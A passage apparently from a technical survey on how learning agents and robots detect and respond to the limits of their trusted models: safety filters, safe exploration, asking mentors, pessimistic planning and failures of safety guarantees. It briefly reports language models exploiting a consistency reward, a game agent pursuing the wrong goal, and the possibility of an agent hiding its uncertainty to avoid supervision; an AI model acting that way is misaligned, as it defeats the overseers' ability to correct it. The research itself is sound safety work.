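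The adaptive conformal method described earlier turns recent errors into a radius. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the predicted next state for the one with the lowest safety value. For example, suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.4, the value falls by 0.3 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the filter intervenes at 0.15 or below. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest value is 0.25, so the filter allows the action, but with a radius of 1 it is 0.10, so the filter switches to the fallback.

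Cao and Bansal compared this filter with no filter, with the filters of Nakamura and Seo and their colleagues, and with ACoFi, a method that checks whether the safety value is consistent from one step to the next. ACoFi can miss an error because the two values it compares come from the same wrong model. When the car entered the slippery zone, ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps.

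In the globe-and-vase simulation described earlier, the new filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions and a success rate comparable to the others. When the model's timing and images were disturbed, it had the highest success rate. UNISafe failed less often under these disturbances but frequently stalled. The new filter also left more trials unfinished than under normal conditions, partly because the original policy had not been trained to resume after an intervention.

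Cao and Bansal tested the four filters on a real robot that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each filter in each of three conditions, a total of 480 runs. They used the failed throws to test whether a filter prevents failures, and the successful ones to test whether it interferes needlessly. When the arm jerked suddenly, their filter and UNISafe prevented many of the failures, while the other two prevented hardly any. When the model received images that were ten steps old, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as theirs. They conclude that their filter reduces failures while preserving task completion.

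But this method reacts only after an error has occurred. At the start of a run, the filter uses its maximum radius because it has few observations. Once the radius has shrunk, it may take several errors to widen it again. With a target miss rate of 20% and the step size that Cao and Bansal use, the radius reaches its maximum after at most five misses in a row if the adjusted rate starts at its target. Their real robot makes 15 decisions a second, so five misses take a third of a second. That is soon enough if the errors start well before the danger, as when a car begins to slide some distance from an obstacle, but too late if the first wrong prediction sends the robot over a ledge.

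### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

Even a model that correctly predicts the range of possible outcomes can lead to an unsafe decision if the filter uses only their average. Seo and Bajcsy give the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may deliver the egg safely or flip it over, depending on how oily the spatula is, which the robot can't see. The filter of Nakamura and colleagues averages over such outcomes, while Seo and Bajcsy's method, LUCID, searches for the worst plausible one.

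They define a plausible outcome by two conditions. The first limits how far the prediction can move from the model's own, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes into account how much variation the model predicts. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, the divergence is (Δ/σ)²/2. A shift of 0.1 therefore gives a divergence of 0.5 if σ is 0.1, but 50 if σ is 0.01. The second condition requires the resulting latent state to resemble those in the training data.

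The method sets both limits using held-out trajectories. For each limit, it records the highest score in every trajectory, so that an entire new trajectory will stay within the limit with a chosen probability. One network then learns to find the worst outcome within the limits, while another learns the safest response.

Seo and Bajcsy tested LUCID on a simulated car in two settings. In one, the steering could reverse at random at each step, and in the other, random disturbances pushed the car off course. They compared each filter with an exact calculation of which states were safe:

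| Filter | Reversed steering: safe states refused | Reversed steering: unsafe states accepted | Pushes: safe states refused | Pushes: unsafe states accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0.6% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Worst of ten sampled outcomes | 5.7% | 2.6% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| LUCID | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| LUCID with ordinary latent distance | 79.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 25.0% |
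| LUCID without the second condition | 38.1% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |

When the filters controlled the car, LUCID's failure rate was 3.8% with reversed steering and 2.1% with pushes, compared with 11.4% and 21.8% for the filter that used the average outcome.

The fourth row is direct evidence that distance in latent space can mislead. With a similarly calibrated threshold, the filter using ordinary distance refused most safe states in one setting and accepted a quarter of the unsafe ones in the other. Cao and Bansal's filter also uses ordinary distance, searching within a radius of the prediction, and they acknowledge that some of the states it considers may be physically impossible. But the radius changes with the observed errors, so this experiment doesn't show how much the problem affects their filter.

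In a more complex simulation, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The blocks' mass, friction and bounciness varied, and the robot wasn't given their values. With a policy trained by DreamerV3, 54% of trials failed without a filter, 54% with the average-outcome filter and 19% with LUCID. The success rate rose from 44% without a filter to 73% with LUCID. With a policy trained by imitation, LUCID reduced failures from 42% to 24% and raised successes from 55% to 63%. Without the second condition, the filter was so cautious that neither policy ever succeeded.

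LUCID also helped when the physical properties were fixed. With the DreamerV3 policy, failures fell from 39% under the average-outcome filter to 18% under LUCID. Seo and Bajcsy attribute the improvement to uncertainty from incomplete observations and from errors in the model itself.

Another test shows more clearly how this caution can leave tasks unfinished. Seo and Bajcsy recorded 100 successful attempts by a human operator and replayed each one under 20 sets of physical conditions. With LUCID, failures fell from 47% to 11%, but successes rose only from 33% to 34%, and unfinished attempts rose from 20% to 55%. The test may overstate the problem, because a recording can't adapt after the filter intervenes, whereas a person or a trained policy might.

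LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13% when used as a safety filter on a real robot serving fried eggs. Seo and Bajcsy also used it to choose among several actions a policy proposed, which raised the success rate from 35% to 70%. It protects only against outcomes within the calibrated limits, so a surface much more slippery than any in the data could still cause a failure.

### When the encoder leaves out the hazard

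*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies what happens when the latent state omits something that determines whether an action is safe. It groups similar latent states and actions into cells and calculates the overlap, the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one unsafe action. A filter that makes a single decision for each cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to avoid every recorded hazard.

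For example, suppose one cell contains 60 safe actions, a second contains 30 safe actions and one hazard, and a third contains 10 safe actions and nine hazards. The overlap is 40%, because a filter that avoids all ten hazards must refuse everything in the second and third cells, including 40 of the 100 safe actions. If the filter could accept one hazard, it could allow the second cell and refuse only 10% of the safe actions.

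The experiment used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze with a block in a random position. Camera images showed the block, and the filter could replace any proposed action with braking. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of producing the latent state for the filter, and calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazards:

| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Goals reached |
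|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block. The three filters reduced that share to 4%, 1% and 7%. The separate encoder let the planner reach far more goals than the other two filters did, but with a few more collisions with walls.

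To check whether each latent state included the block, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that were identical except for the block's position. The proposed action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. With the first world model, the two scenes had almost the same latent state, and the filter never distinguished them, refusing the action in both scenes for 484 pairs and accepting it in both for 116. The filter with the separate encoder made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of pairs.

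The missing block doesn't explain all the needless refusals. The same type of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions even when it received the true positions of the ball and the block, only slightly fewer than the 30.2% with the first world model. The separate encoder may therefore also have helped by presenting the information in a form the classifier could use more easily. The results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration used random actions, so the 2% limit doesn't strictly apply to actions a planner chooses.

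Comparing predictions with later observations would not solve this problem. If the encoder leaves the block out of both the predicted and observed latent states, the two can match until the ball hits the block. A second encoder can recover a hazard that the first one discarded, but only if the hazard appears in the image. It could not reveal how much oil is on the spatula if the image doesn't show the oil.

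## What an agent should do at the boundary and beyond it

An agent can use the tests described so far to detect that it is near the edge of its trusted region or past it, but it still has to choose what to do next. It can stay inside the region, use a fallback to return, ask someone who knows more, or plan for the worst outcome it considers possible. Each response requires preparation before the agent reaches the boundary.

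### Staying inside

An agent can stay inside the boundary only if it always has an action that keeps it there. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a result, obtained with Sarah Liaw, for an agent that has such an action but nobody to ask for help. At each step, the agent either commits to the policy it learned in training or abstains. Abstaining gives the agent no reward and no information. Committing brings reward in situations like those in training, but in very unfamiliar ones the loss can be arbitrarily large.

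The agent can measure how far each situation is from its training data, and it assumes that the reward changes by a limited amount per unit of distance. Suppose that committing earns at least 0 in a fully familiar situation and that the reward changes by at most 1 per unit. Committing at a distance of 2 can then lose at most 2. If the agent does this 100 times in a run of 10,000 steps, it loses at most 0.02 per step on average. The agent therefore commits within a certain radius of its training data unless it has enough evidence that committing there loses reward, and always abstains beyond that radius. A longer run justifies a larger radius because it spreads the losses over more steps.

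Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average loss per step, relative to the best policy, approaches zero as the run gets longer. The proof assumes that each situation arises independently of what came before, so no mistake can trap the agent. It also assumes that the reward falls gradually, which rules out a sudden drop just inside the radius.

### Returning by a fallback

A fallback lets an agent go a little way past the boundary, provided it can get back. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a baseline policy that is safe but not very good, such as a cautious helicopter controller. The agent records states from the baseline's runs together with the actions taken there. A new state counts as known if its distance from the nearest recorded state is at most a threshold θ, and as unknown otherwise. García and Fernández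 separately divide states into error states, where an episode ends in damage or injury, and the rest. The two divisions give four combinations:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The baseline's states, where the agent starts | Empty by assumption |
| Unknown | States that better policies may pass through | Every crash |

The agent first learns to imitate the baseline. It then adds small random changes to its actions and looks for improvements. If a change takes it into an unknown state, the baseline takes over and brings it back. Without these changes, the agent would never crash, but it would never improve. With larger changes, it finds new behaviour faster, but damage is more likely.

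The assumption in the table's top right cell depends on the threshold θ. Suppose height is the only variable and the lowest recorded state is 2 metres above the ground. With a threshold of 1 metre, the baseline takes over once the helicopter drops below 1 metre. With a threshold of 3 metres, even a state at ground level would count as known. The method also needs a baseline that can recover from states it would never have entered on its own, and changes small enough that no single action leads from a known state to a crash.

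*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) computes a way back to known states instead of assuming that a baseline can find one. The algorithm extends E3 to limit harm during exploration. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected discounted total cost must stay within a budget. The agent explores unknown states as E3 does, but when it risks exceeding the budget, it switches to an escape policy that returns to known states as quickly as possible.

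The agent has little data about unknown states, so it computes the escape policy for the worst model in an uncertainty set. One such set contains all transition probabilities within a distance ψ of the observed frequencies, where the distance adds up the differences over all next states. Suppose that an action has led back to the known states in 80% of trials and left the agent where it was in the rest, and that each attempt costs 1:

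| ψ | Lowest chance of returning per attempt | Highest expected cost of escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 30% | 3.3 |
| 1.6 | 0% | Unlimited without discounting |

With 3 units of its budget left, the agent can be in this state without exceeding its budget if ψ is 0.2, but not if ψ is 1.0. An agent that has never tried the action has no observed frequencies to limit the worst case, so it needs prior knowledge to plan an escape at all.

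Bossens and Bishop prove that, with high probability, E4 keeps to its budget throughout learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. However, they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited expected number of steps. E4 can therefore limit machine wear or fuel use, but the theorem doesn't cover a world where the agent can fall off a cliff and be unable to get back.

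### Asking someone who knows more

Plaut uses an example called "Heaven or Hell" to explain why an agent may need help. Of two untried actions, one leads to a high reward forever and the other to no reward forever. The agent can't tell from experience which is which, and it can't undo its choice. A more accurate model doesn't always help. In another of Plaut's examples, a robot has learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and then finds a vase there. It might predict perfectly that its arm will break the vase, but its training doesn't establish whether that is good, bad or neutral.

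In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019), an agent can delegate some of its actions to an adviser. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) summarize the result as a limit on regret in worlds where some mistakes are permanent. The result assumes an expert adviser and a finite set of models that includes the true one. In "Heaven or Hell", two models would be enough, one for each possible position of the trap. If the adviser never walks into a trap, a single delegated action shows which model is right.

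Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider a finite set of models unrealistic for many applications. They instead assume that the agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe, minus the agent's own chance. If the mentor's chance is 99% and the regret is 0.01, the agent's chance is 98%. An agent with low regret can therefore still be unsafe if the mentor is careless, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

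The agent never observes how dangerous its actions were, so it relies on an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, copying what the mentor would do in a situation at distance d changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d. If L is 0.1 and d is 0.02, copying adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the range of situations into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent in the next section.

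For example, suppose an agent faces a million situations spread evenly over 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections then contain no question, and the agent guesses wrongly in about half of them, or about 450,000 steps. Under local generalization with L = 1, a wrong action can add an average risk of 1 in 40,000. At that risk, the agent's chance of surviving all those steps is about 1 in 77,000.

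The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could learn when mistakes are harmless. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and works as follows:

1. At random steps, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. At other steps, pick a policy at random according to the weights and look up its action.
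3. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it is too far away, ask.
4. Otherwise, take the action.

Learning limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm each mistake can do. If a single number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, L is 1 and the run lasts a million steps, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total is at most about 0.01. The agent asks about 100,000 times at random and at most about 10,000 times because a situation is unfamiliar.

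With n numbers describing each situation and a run of T steps, the number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)), again without the other factors. The share of steps on which the agent asks therefore falls towards zero, but extremely slowly if n is large:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps until the share is 10% | Regret after a million steps |
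|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10⁶ | 0.01 |
| 2 | 25% | 10¹⁰ | 0.06 |
| 10 | 72% | 10⁴² | 0.52 |

These are upper bounds for one algorithm, so a better algorithm might ask far fewer questions. But the omitted factors can also make the bounds larger, such as the greatest distance between any two situations, raised to the power n. If the agent keeps meeting situations further and further from anything it has seen, the number of questions may not level off.

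Plaut reports a later theorem for worlds in which actions affect what happens next. The agent's average loss of reward compared with the mentor and its rate of asking the mentor for help both approach zero there too, without resets. Plaut doesn't intend the algorithm for practical use. It has to compute distances between situations perfectly, and those distances must reflect differences in risk. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so they can be close together. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would have to treat the two spots as far apart.

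### Acting on the worst case

An agent can also plan for the worst case. Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with a set of world models that includes the true one and assigns each a probability, which it updates as it observes the world. Before acting, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected return across these models is highest.

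Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 8%, and the rest share 2%. These three predict returns of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for a bold plan, and all predict 0.5 for a cautious one. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the top two models and chooses the bold plan. With β = 0.95, it has to include the third, so the bold plan's worst-case return falls to 0.1 and the agent chooses the cautious plan.

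Such an agent has little reason to explore, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. To decide when, it samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities and calculates the return the mentor would get. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random amount. For example, if the mentor's return would be 0.8, the agent's worst case is 0.5 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with 15% probability. It always defers if every plan has a worst-case return of zero.

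Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its chance of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers never thought of that event. Suppose nobody has ever opened a certain valve in a factory. One possible model matches the true one except that all reward stops forever once the valve is open. Until someone opens it, both models fit every observation equally well, so data can't make the false model less probable relative to the true one. If β is high enough for the agent to include the false model, any plan to open the valve has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers. If the mentor then opens the valve without harm, this refutes the false model, and the agent may open the valve in future.

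The chance that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the false model. If w is 1 in 100,000, a bound of 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Having the mentor take every action for a period can help, because it raises the false model's probability along with the true model's.

The theorem applies equally to harmful and useful events, so the agent may refuse a harmless innovation for the same reason it avoids a disaster. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

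But these results describe only what happens eventually. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor or how often it defers along the way, and the calculation is practical only for very simple sets of models. Their work shows that a strongly pessimistic agent can still become competent, but not that anyone could build such an agent for a complicated world.

### Boundaries that people declare in advance

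People can set some of an agent's boundaries for it. Engineers of automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself. For example, it might cover motorways in daylight and dry weather, at up to 100 kilometres per hour. People can inspect and test such a boundary before anyone uses the vehicle, and a rule that excludes rain works even if the vehicle's model gives high confidence to wrong predictions about wet roads.

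A declared boundary works only if the designers thought of the relevant condition and the vehicle can detect it. If the rule doesn't mention spilled oil, the vehicle may treat an oily road as inside the domain. The designers also have to decide what happens when conditions change during a journey. A vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour when rain starts must still be able to slow down or hand over control in the rain.

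A July 2026 proposal from Stanford Law School applies similar requirements to learned world models. It calls for validating each model for its intended use, such as moving physical equipment or supporting a safety certificate. Developers would have to measure how safely a system performs at the edge of the model's demonstrated competence, including in conditions that the model omits or misrepresents. They would also have to record what the system perceived, what state it inferred, what it did, and when people or safety mechanisms intervened. The proposal gives no test results and sets no numerical thresholds.

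Researchers working on guaranteed-safe AI aim to prove that a system's actions meet a safety specification according to a stated world model. Such a proof is only as reliable as the model, so one idea is to compare the model's predictions with observations during operation and switch to a safe mode when they conflict. Suppose the model predicts that a car will brake at between 6 and 8 metres per second squared. A measurement of 5 contradicts this, so proofs that rely on the model no longer apply. When the model predicts probabilities, it may take a series of observations to reveal a conflict. For example, if the model is right that an event has a 1% chance, the probability of seeing it at least 10 times in 100 independent trials is below one in ten million.

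The safe mode can't depend on the assumption that has just failed, and it must start while there is still time for it to work. If a car first brakes hard when it has to stop for a wall, any weakness in the brakes may show up too late. Braking hard farther from the wall would reveal the problem in time.

### Whether language models can judge their own competence

An agent built on a language model often has no separate world model whose errors it can measure, so designers may rely on the language model itself to judge whether it can do a task. Plaut tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability each model gave its top answer as a measure of confidence. Models fine-tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, and the more capable ones were no better calibrated. But their probabilities helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, especially in the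 more capable models. Singh similarly found that disagreement between networks gave a useful ranking but was poorly scaled.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on a wider range of tasks. One task gives the model a difficult question and then asks whether it knows how to solve it. The model scores a point for a correct answer followed by "yes" or a wrong answer followed by "no". This score has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that gets 20% of the questions right can score 80% by always saying "no", without identifying any question it can answer.

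The benchmark also compares the models with 36 people in three groups. The lowest-scoring group outscored the median model by 18.1% on metacognition, which includes matching confidence to accuracy, and by 50.6% on self-awareness, which includes the yes-or-no task. Self-awareness also includes recognizing one's own writing, where the researchers set the human score at 100% based on a pilot, so the gap doesn't reflect judgement of competence alone. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025.

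Training can make these judgements more consistent. In *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), a language model invents tasks it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges each task eight times. Its reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. In the main test, the model generates tasks of each kind, and the test checks whether it later classifies them the same way. Consistency rose from 33.6% to 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.2% to 48.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The "28%" gain in the paper's summary is the relative increase for Llama. Progress levelled off after 25 to 30 rounds.

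The reward depends on consistency, so a model that wrongly judges a task feasible all eight times still gets the full reward. Kale and Dhami also found that models exploited the reward with overly simple or complex tasks, and they added filters to prevent this. On an outside test with 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions, the F1 score rose from 56.1 to 63.1 for Llama and from 62.2 to 68.3 for Qwen. These final scores are modest if F1 treats unanswerable questions as the class to detect, because a model that called every question unanswerable would then score 66.7.

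### Agents that quit or ask

A model with imperfect judgement may still behave more safely if it is allowed to stop. Plaut and colleagues tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that required tools. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The agents received the standard instructions, a sentence telling them they could quit, or detailed instructions to quit when they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information.

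| Instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Detailed instructions on when to quit | +0.40 | −0.03 |

With the proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 on average, though helpfulness sometimes fell further. The experiment didn't include a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so some of the improvement may come from the general reminder about safety. Plaut also notes that the results come from a single benchmark.

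An agent that could ask for help did less well in CoinRun, a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent eventually collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. It could still jump gaps and avoid enemies, but it had learned to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers then let it call a mentor, who took over for the rest of the level.

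They compared several rules for when to call for help, including disagreement between networks and how unusual the image or its internal representation was. These rules did no better than calling at random at the start of a level. The two best rules were to call when no action had a high enough probability, and to call with a fixed probability at every step. The second rule works because an agent still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin, and running to the wall does no harm in this game. Help might come too late if pursuing the wrong goal were dangerous.

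### Whether caution makes an agent useless

The quitting experiment gives little support to the objection that all these responses would make an agent so cautious that it achieves little or asks too often. Average helpfulness fell by 0.03, which is equivalent to one or two of the 144 tasks falling from full marks to zero. However, the tasks came from a benchmark meant to identify risks, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agents would abandon ordinary work.

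The objection is stronger for robots in unfamiliar conditions. In the block-pulling simulation described earlier, UNISafe left more trials unfinished but also raised the success rate, so the caution was worthwhile there. In the LUCID test that replayed human demonstrations, almost all of the avoided failures became unfinished attempts rather than successes. The value of that change depends on how much worse a failure is than an unfinished task.

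In practice, how often agents can ask for help depends on how much time people have to answer. Suppose an agent makes a decision every ten seconds and asks about 10% of them, and each answer takes a person 20 seconds. One person can serve at most five agents. If the agents ask about 1% of decisions, one person can serve fifty. A robot that makes 15 decisions a second and asks about 10% of them would ask more than once a second, so it would need to ask about whole plans instead of single actions. It would also need a safe way to wait for the answer.

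Plaut accepts that asking for help may become impractical with too many agents per supervisor, but argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision. Commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway, so he also studies agents that abstain without help. He acknowledges that an agent with the wrong goals might hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. His approach is meant to shape an agent during training by leaving it uncertain about its objective, which gives it a reason to ask. It is not meant to detect an agent that is already deceptive.

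## When the boundary is drawn in the wrong place

An agent can take all these precautions and still trust its model where it shouldn't. Its trusted region depends on assumptions about the world, past data, and the agent's ability to recognize unfamiliar situations. Its goal must also be defined in terms that keep a clear meaning in the situations it meets. If any of these fails, the agent can be confidently wrong, often with no sign of the error in its own calculations.

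### Guarantees that depend on unknown constants

SafeOpt and its successors are methods for safe Bayesian optimization. Their safety guarantee holds only if the band μ(x) ± βσ(x) contains the true values everywhere, and the right β depends on the norm of the unknown function.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they know of replaces the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant between 2 and 4. To test this, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each. With β fixed at 2, the band missed part of the function in 27% of cases on average, though the rate varied greatly between functions. The measurements covered only a quarter of the range on which they checked the band. Far from any data, the band is ±2 around zero, but a function with a norm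 of 10 can reach 10.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function generated the same way. The theoretical β was meant to keep unsafe runs below 1%, or 100 runs.

| How the researchers set β | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From theory, with the true norm | 0 |
| From theory, with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The formula worked well, but only with a number that nobody would have in practice. Guessing very high doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example with a single observation, raising the limit on the norm from 1 to 10 would shrink the trusted distance from 0.54 to 0.05, and the agent might never find anything new to try. It is also hard to know which guesses are high. Mathematicians understand the norm well, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a realistic limit on it from what engineers know about a machine. *Safety in safe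 Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) repeats this conclusion.

Other researchers estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does so separately for different parts of the range, so that the agent can be less cautious where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives statistical guarantees for its estimate, proves that the resulting algorithm is safe, and tests it on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum. But data alone can't determine the norm, because a narrow spike between two measured settings would make the norm much larger without changing the measurements. Any guarantee of this kind therefore needs an assumption about which functions the agent is likely to meet.

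The alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, LoSBO, doesn't use the norm for safety at all. It needs a maximum slope L and a maximum measurement error E. After a reading of y at one setting, it accepts another setting at distance d if

y − E − L × d ≥ h

where h is the safety threshold. In the earlier example of a growing safe region, L was 2 and h was 0. A reading of 1 with an error of at most 0.1 would certify settings up to 0.45. The Gaussian process now only helps to choose where to measure next, so a bad β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

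LoSBO isn't proven to find the best safe setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores poorly in some unusual cases, though they didn't encounter any. Its constants have a clear physical meaning, so an engineer can argue about their values, but those values can still be wrong. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so if its standard deviation is 0.1 and the engineer sets the noise bound E to 0.3, about one reading in 740 will be too high by more than E. Estimating L during the search doesn't solve the problem, because the measurements used for the estimate would also have to be safe.

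### Keeping several models in play

When its assumptions are doubtful, an agent can avoid relying on a single model. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans for the worst of several models, but its guarantee requires the true world to be one of them. Infra-Bayesian proposals try to relax this requirement. They replace the ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, which assigns a probability to every event, with a set of probability distributions that can leave some probabilities unspecified. The agent judges each plan by its lowest expected return over the set.

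Suppose an agent driving a delivery van can take a short cut, which earns 1 if all goes well and loses 20 if the van skids, or a longer route that always earns 0.5. Under one hypothesis, the chance of a skid on any given day is somewhere between 1% and 10%. The short cut is worth 0.79 on average at 1% and −1.1 at 10%, so the agent takes the longer route. The chance may depend on the weather, the tyres and things the model has no variables for. The hypothesis is still true as long as the chance stays within that range, so the agent doesn't need a correct description of how skids happen.

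If the chance of a skid rises to 30%, however, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer holds. If the designer allows any chance from 0 to 100%, the van will never take a route on which it might skid. Using a set of models makes a false assumption less likely, but the designer still has to decide how wide to make the set.

Some proposals for guaranteed-safe AI combine such sets with several scientific explanations of the same system, each with its own level of detail and domain of validity. Where two domains overlap, the agent can compare the predictions. Suppose one model treats a car as a single mass and has a stated domain of any dry road, while another includes the tyres and has a stated domain of any speed above 10 metres per second. Both cover a car on a dry road at 20 metres per second. If one predicts a stopping distance of 25 metres and the other 33, at least one of the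 stated domains is too wide. Agreement is weaker evidence that the domains are right, since the two models may share a mistake.

To prove a policy safe in such a model, a computer could divide the continuous states into a finite number of cells and give each transition between cells a range of probabilities. Larger cells require less computation but widen these ranges, perhaps so much that no useful policy can be proved safe. Supporters find this failure acceptable because a policy that isn't proved safe won't be used. Critics doubt that the method could work for a model of anything as large as the real world. At least one supporter agrees that existing methods won't scale well, and considers a framework for building the world model the hardest part of the plan.

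*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One component generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. Both use explicit probabilities. The system could act as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking it if that probability is too high.

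Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The first two predict no harm from an action, and the third predicts a 50% chance of harm. The overall probability of harm is 5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action, even though the most probable theory predicts no harm. But averaging can also hide a danger. If a theory with a probability of 0.1% predicts certain disaster, it adds only 0.1% to the total, and the guardrail may allow the action. An agent that planned for the worst case would refuse if that theory were among those it considered. Neither method helps if no theory includes the hazard. Scientist AI is a research plan, so we don't yet know how well a real system would estimate these probabilities.

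### When the world changes

A model can be accurate when an agent tests it and wrong a month later because brakes have worn, a floor has a new surface or other drivers have changed their habits. Many of the algorithms described so far cannot respond to such changes. R-max never reclassifies a known state as unknown. SafeOpt and LoSBO add new settings to their safe set but never remove old ones. The safe region in Yang and colleagues' algorithm never shrinks either, which is an advantage in a fixed world but becomes dangerous when the world changes.

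jessicat (2016), in *Reliable prediction*, argues that most guarantees in statistical learning theory are too weak for high-stakes use, because new situations don't always resemble the training data and a single mistake can be catastrophic. She suggests that a predictor should either be reliable or indicate when it might not be. For a changing world, this means that data must lose value as they age.

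One way to do this is to treat time as another kind of distance. In the earlier Lipschitz example, with a training error of 0.05, an L of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.15, the agent could trust its model out to a distance of 0.5. If the error can also rise by 0.01 a day, the distance after t days is

(0.15 − 0.05 − 0.01t) / 0.2 = 0.5 − 0.05t

The trusted region shrinks every day and disappears after ten days unless the agent collects new data. The agent has to revisit places it already knows often enough to keep a trusted route to its goal and to its fallback.

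Change also limits how accurate the model can ever become. Consider the biased coin from the discussion of KWIK learning, and suppose its probability of heads can drift by up to v per toss. If the agent uses its n most recent tosses and accepts a failure probability of δ, its error is at most about

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n) + vn/2

More tosses reduce the first term, which comes from chance, but increase the second, because the coin may have changed since the older tosses. With δ = 0.05 and v = 0.0001, the best choice is about 570 tosses, which limits the error to 0.085. Using 18,445 tosses would limit the error to 0.01 if the coin never changed, but here the limit would be more than 0.9.

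These calculations need a limit on the speed of change, another constant that someone has to guess, and they don't cover sudden changes. The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès needs no such limit, but it responds only after the model has made errors. An agent also can't notice a change in a place it hasn't visited since the change happened. The best protection against this is a fallback that works under a wide range of conditions, and a careful test when the agent returns after a long absence.

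### When unfamiliar inputs look familiar

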